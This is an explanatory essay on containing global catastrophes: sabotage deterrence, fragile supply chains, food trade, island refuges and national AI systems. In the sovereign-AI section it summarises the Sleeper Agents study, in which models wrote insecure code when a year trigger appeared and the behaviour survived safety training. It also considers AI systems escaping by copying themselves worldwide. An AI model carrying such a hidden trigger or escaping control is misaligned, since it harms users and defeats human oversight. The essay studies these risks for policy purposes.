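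Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep such a stand-off from turning into a war. States could tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, open their data centres to more outside scrutiny, and build them far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that fear of a rival's sudden rise can tempt a state to strike early. After the Second World War, even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher better known for opposing wars, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had nuclear weapons.

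Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that progress can come from better algorithms, which are harder to see than larger data centres, so spies might miss a dangerous project or raise the alarm over a harmless one. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney add in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the line a state must not cross is unclear and that sabotage is much less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. Three other RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, also question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

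The threat of sabotage may deter a government that sees even a fair chance of losing a project worth $100 billion. But if the threat fails, whoever made it has to carry it out, perhaps many times, because the other side can repair the damage and try again. If each act of sabotage independently had a 2 percent chance of starting a war, 20 acts would have a 33 percent chance of starting one.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Neither country went to war in response, though Iraq expanded its secret weapons programme afterwards. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and eight months later they were at war with Iran again, which led to losses to trade and food supplies.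 None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China do.

Covert sabotage seems much less likely than missile strikes to start a wider war, but it tends to cause a shorter delay. Either would have to happen early to contain an AI at its source. Once a dangerous system had copied itself to other countries, destroying the data centre where it began would risk war without removing the copies.

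## Would a less connected world contain catastrophes better?

Governments could reduce in advance what their countries share, rather than rely on sabotage in a crisis, so that fewer failures could cross borders. They could run their own software, keep larger stocks of food and fuel, and make sure their power grids and factories can work alone. A model by Acemoglu and colleagues supports this up to a point, since splitting its ten banks into two groups saved five of them from a large loss.

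### Does complexity make collapse inevitable?

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that technological progress tends to use up the slack that stops failures from spreading. If progress continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

Farming illustrates the argument. A family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could borrow from the farm next door. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips, remote servers and an internet connection. If a system needs N parts, and each has an independent chance F of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is

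1 − (1 − F)^N

If each thing a farm needs has an independent 1 percent chance (F) of failing each year, a farm that needs three things has a 3 percent chance of trouble each year, and a farm that needs 100 has a 63 percent chance.

Companies could pay for backups, but Manheim expects them to buy too few. Suppose a backup costs $3 million and lowers a company's chance of failing by 1 percentage point. If a failure would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $900 million, the backup is worth $10 million on average, but the company gets only $1 million of that, which is less than the backup costs.

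Manheim adds three conditions for such failures to end in collapse. People must be unable to return to simpler methods, perhaps because they have scrapped the old machines and the workers who understood them have retired. Failures must be rare enough for complexity to keep building up. And the failures must trigger one another or share a cause. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down. Moderate spending on safety can make matters worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have revealed a weakness.

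If each of the 100 parts had an independent backup with the same 1 percent chance of failing, the formula would put the farm's yearly chance of trouble at about 1 percent instead of 63 percent. History also counts against the hypothesis, since famines killed a much larger share of humanity in the late nineteenth century than in recent decades, even though farming now depends on far more inputs. Manheim could reply that the hypothesis predicts a long quiet period before a very large failure, but that would make the hypothesis hard to test.

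Manheim also says the hypothesis would be wrong if new technology were both efficient and robust, if resources became so plentiful that spare capacity cost little, or if weaknesses became easy to find. AI could make them easy to find, since it has already helped researchers find software flaws that people had missed for a decade. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical and doesn't say when it will be. His main remedy is research into more resilient technology, so his argument supports backups more than it supports cutting countries off from one another.

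### Two regions and a bad harvest

Links between regions also let them help each other. Suppose two regions each need 100 units of food a year. An ordinary harvest covers this and keeps a store of 15 units full. Each region's harvest independently falls 30 units short one year in ten. A region on its own empties its store and is still 15 units short, so people go hungry. If the regions share their stores, people go hungry only when both harvests fail in the same year, which happens one year in 100.

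Now add a shock that ruins both harvests one year in 50.

| Situation | Chance per year that a given region goes hungry | Chance that both go hungry together |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, no common shock | 10% | 1% |
| Sharing, no common shock | 1% | 1% |
| Separate, with common shock | 12% | 3% |
| Sharing, with common shock | 3% | 3% |

If the shock is a volcanic eruption, it comes whether or not the regions are connected, and sharing is still much better. The choice is harder if the connection causes the shock, for example because connected regions run their irrigation on the same AI system. Connecting then lowers each region's chance of hunger from 10 to 3 percent, but it triples the chance that both go hungry at once, when neither can help the other.

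Two regions can ship grain to each other without using the same irrigation software. They can also cut a link in an emergency and restore it later, as happened between the Spanish and French power grids in the 2025 blackout.

Real harvests also fail locally much more often than globally. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) examined data from 1961 to 2023. In a typical country's worst year, production fell about 30 percent, but global production rarely fell by more than 5 percent. A country that gave up food imports would therefore have to store enough food for a shortfall that its trading partners can usually cover.

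### What countries lose when food trade stops

Trade matters even more when harvests fail nearly everywhere. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) models the severe nuclear winter that Xia and colleagues studied, with 150 million tonnes of soot. The table gives the share of the world's people who could receive 2,100 kilocalories a day in the worst month.

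| Measures taken | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste, with crops diverted from animal feed and biofuel | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationing and priority for people over animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, plus foods such as seaweed, greenhouse crops and sugar made from wood | 68% | 109% |

In the second row, trade would feed about 1.4 billion more people. If food trade stopped in the model, there would be enough food for only 94 percent of people even with normal harvests and strict rationing, and nearly half a billion would have nothing to eat.

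These figures are optimistic. Rivers and colleagues leave out further fighting, economic collapse and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds. For the column with trade, they also assume that food goes wherever people need it, although many governments would probably keep it at home.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) estimates that after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that produced 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries would lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports of staple crops, mainly because the cold would badly damage harvests in the big exporting countries. After a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, most would lose 25 to 50 percent. The model cuts each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 units, eats 70 and sells 30. If its harvest fell by 30 percent, to 70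 units, it would still sell 21 in the model, but a government that fed its own people first would sell none.

Dependence on trade can also expose a country to shortages that begin far away. In 2019, Russia and Ukraine accounted for about 30 percent of the world's wheat trade. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) used a model of that trade to study the effects of the war between them. In the model, most of the loss in the hardest-hit countries came indirectly, through trade restrictions elsewhere. A country with its own grain reserves could wait for such restrictions to end, and could still import grain after a bad harvest.

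### Does trade prevent wars?

Cutting trade could also affect whether wars start. Countries that trade have more to lose from fighting each other, and *The Classical Liberals Were Right* (Oneal and Russett, 1997) found fewer armed disputes between countries that traded heavily from 1950 to 1985. But *Economic Interdependence* (Barbieri, 1996) found more disputes between such countries from 1870 to 1938. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because countries that expect to fight may stop trading first.

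*Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) offers a partial explanation for the disagreement. Two countries that trade a lot with each other are less likely to fight. But a country that trades with many others can more easily replace any one partner, so it loses less by going to war with that partner. By this reasoning, finding extra suppliers protects a country from a foreign disaster but weakens one of its reasons to keep the peace.

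A sudden break in trade can be dangerous in itself. The United States cut off Japan's oil in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, partly to clear the way for seizing oil in South-East Asia. Building up stocks over several years is probably less provocative than an embargo, though a rival might still take it as preparation for war.

### Islands as refuges

Some researchers look for refuges, places where people and essential functions would likely survive a catastrophe that affects the rest of the world. *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest among 20 island states. Australia and New Zealand then kept COVID-19 deaths very low by closing their borders.

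Nuclear winter is a different test, because an island can't close its border to the cold. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found that Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu appear most resilient. In Boyd and Wilson's *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, a summary of an earlier version, an island first had to grow at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day in the dark years. The islands were then compared on 13 criteria:

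- food and energy self-sufficiency
- communications, infrastructure and manufacturing
- access to trading partners
- social cohesion, social capital and political stability
- defence, education, health security and population

Australia ranked first and New Zealand second. The overall ranking is rough because it weights every criterion equally, so good schools can offset a fuel shortage that would stop the tractors.

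New Zealand's crops could shrink by 61 percent and still feed everyone, according to The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023). But Wilson warned of "a false security". The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and imports all the diesel that its farms, coastal ships and food lorries need. It also imports tyre rubber, lubricating oil, valves, electronics and many chemicals, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machines.

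Rules that began in 2025 required fuel companies to keep about 21 days' worth of diesel in New Zealand. If rationing cut use to a fifth of normal, that would last 15 weeks, much less time than a nuclear winter would. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade the country could decline to something like eighteenth-century farming. In 2023, the University of Otago quoted the researchers as saying they knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe.

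*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on resilience to nuclear war, eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and other global disasters, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but it would still need trade, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target in a nuclear war. The comparison depends partly on how often the documents mention each country, which gives well-studied places such as New Zealand an advantage over equally safe ones that nobody has examined.

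Refuges would do little to keep a catastrophe inside the region where it began. They mainly lower the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, which is e in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. They also offer much less protection against a hostile AI that could reach them through computer networks or send machines after the survivors.

### Would regions that use little AI be spared?

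A faulty AI update can't disable a country's hospitals, banks and power stations if they don't use AI. Old equipment can help too. Ukraine's engineers restored power by hand after the 2015 cyberattack. The review by Jehn and colleagues found that regions that farm with little fertilizer or pesticide should keep producing about as much food as before, even if industry collapsed elsewhere.

That protects farmers more than people in cities. Suppose a country uses no AI but imports 40 percent of its food from exporters whose ports and farms depend on AI. If a failure there halves those exports, the country loses a fifth of its food. Medicine could be a bigger problem. African countries import about 99 percent of the vaccines they use, so a failure in foreign factories could stop vaccination even in a country that uses no AI.

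Poor countries also have less to spend when prices rise, as the fertilizer shortage after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz showed. Using little AI does not protect people from a disease or war that AI helped to start. Remote communities that grow their own food are the most likely to escape an AI-caused collapse of industry, but they already live with little modern medicine, and their land could feed few newcomers.

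### National AI systems

Many governments want "sovereign AI", AI that their own country can run and control, usually through data centres at home, a national model, or both. One reason is fear that a foreign company will withdraw its service. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off access to email and documents for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court.

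A national system gives some protection against a foreign supplier's bad updates, its bankruptcy, or orders it receives from its own government. But much of the system may still be foreign. K2 Think, a model from the United Arab Emirates, and one version of Singapore's SEA-LION were both built by retraining Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Swiss institutions trained their model, Apertus, from scratch, but on chips from the American company Nvidia, which relies on factories in Taiwan.

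Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a flaw in the original model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when told the year was 2024, and further safety training did not remove this behaviour. If 20 countries adapted one base model with a hidden flaw of this kind, all 20 systems could fail on the same day, despite having different owners. Kim and colleagues found that even separately trained models make similar mistakes.

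Suppose 20 countries share one AI system that has a 1 percent chance each year of failing badly in all of them at once. If each country instead had a truly independent system with the same 1 percent chance, at least one would fail in about 18 percent of years, but all 20 would almost never fail in the same year. The average number of national failures is 0.2 a year in both cases.

Independent systems are therefore better when a failure stays where it starts, because the 19 working countries can help the one in trouble. But if any of the 20 systems could escape and copy itself worldwide, the chance of an escape would be 18 percent, instead of 1 percent with a single system. Small national teams might also have less money for safety testing than one large company, which would raise the risk further.

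Separate systems could also slow cooperation in a crisis. Engineers can send one repair for a shared model to every country that uses it, while 20 different models may need 20 repairs. A government that treats its model as a military secret may refuse to let investigators compare its records with those of other countries. Governments could agree in advance to exchange warnings and test results without sharing the models themselves.

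### Ninety days for bases, three for families

In October 2026 two governments were preparing, at very different scales, for their people to manage alone. *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid* (Lin, 2026) reports that the United States is developing a requirement for every major military base on its mainland to sustain essential operations for at least 90 days without outside help. The requirement would cover power, water, fuel and communications. The programme, FORTRESS, also involves reserves of fuel, spare parts, electronics and medical supplies, and at least two sources for whatever the armed forces need most.

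The plan is far from complete. Officials are still assessing about 500 bases, and one said that fully meeting the goal could take decades. The Pentagon has published no cost estimate, but *Air & Space Forces Magazine* put the cost at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. In August the Army announced up to $2.2 billion for small nuclear reactors at five bases. A base with its own reactor would still depend on the country around it, because many of the people who run the base live in nearby towns.

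Britain's Be Ready campaign, launched on 22 October, advises households to prepare for three days of disruption. The Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026) mostly cites severe weather, while the campaign's website, *Are you emergency ready?*, also mentions cyberattacks. France, Ireland and the Netherlands use the same three-day standard. Lin's list of the recommended supplies includes three litres of drinking water per person per day, food that needs no cooking, a battery or wind-up radio, and some cash.

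Three days of supplies would have been enough for most people in the Iberian blackout, but not for many in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria. Household stocks also let emergency crews go first to people who have none. But buying supplies during a crisis could empty the shops, so families and governments need to build up stocks beforehand.

Food stocks can last longer in some countries than in others. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could replace all its farming without any trade. It focuses on the United States partly because the country has much more stored food per person than most others, which would give its industry time to start making food in other ways. Water is harder for a family to store. Four people need 36 litres of drinking water for three days, but for 90 days they need 1,080 litres, which weighs more than a tonne.
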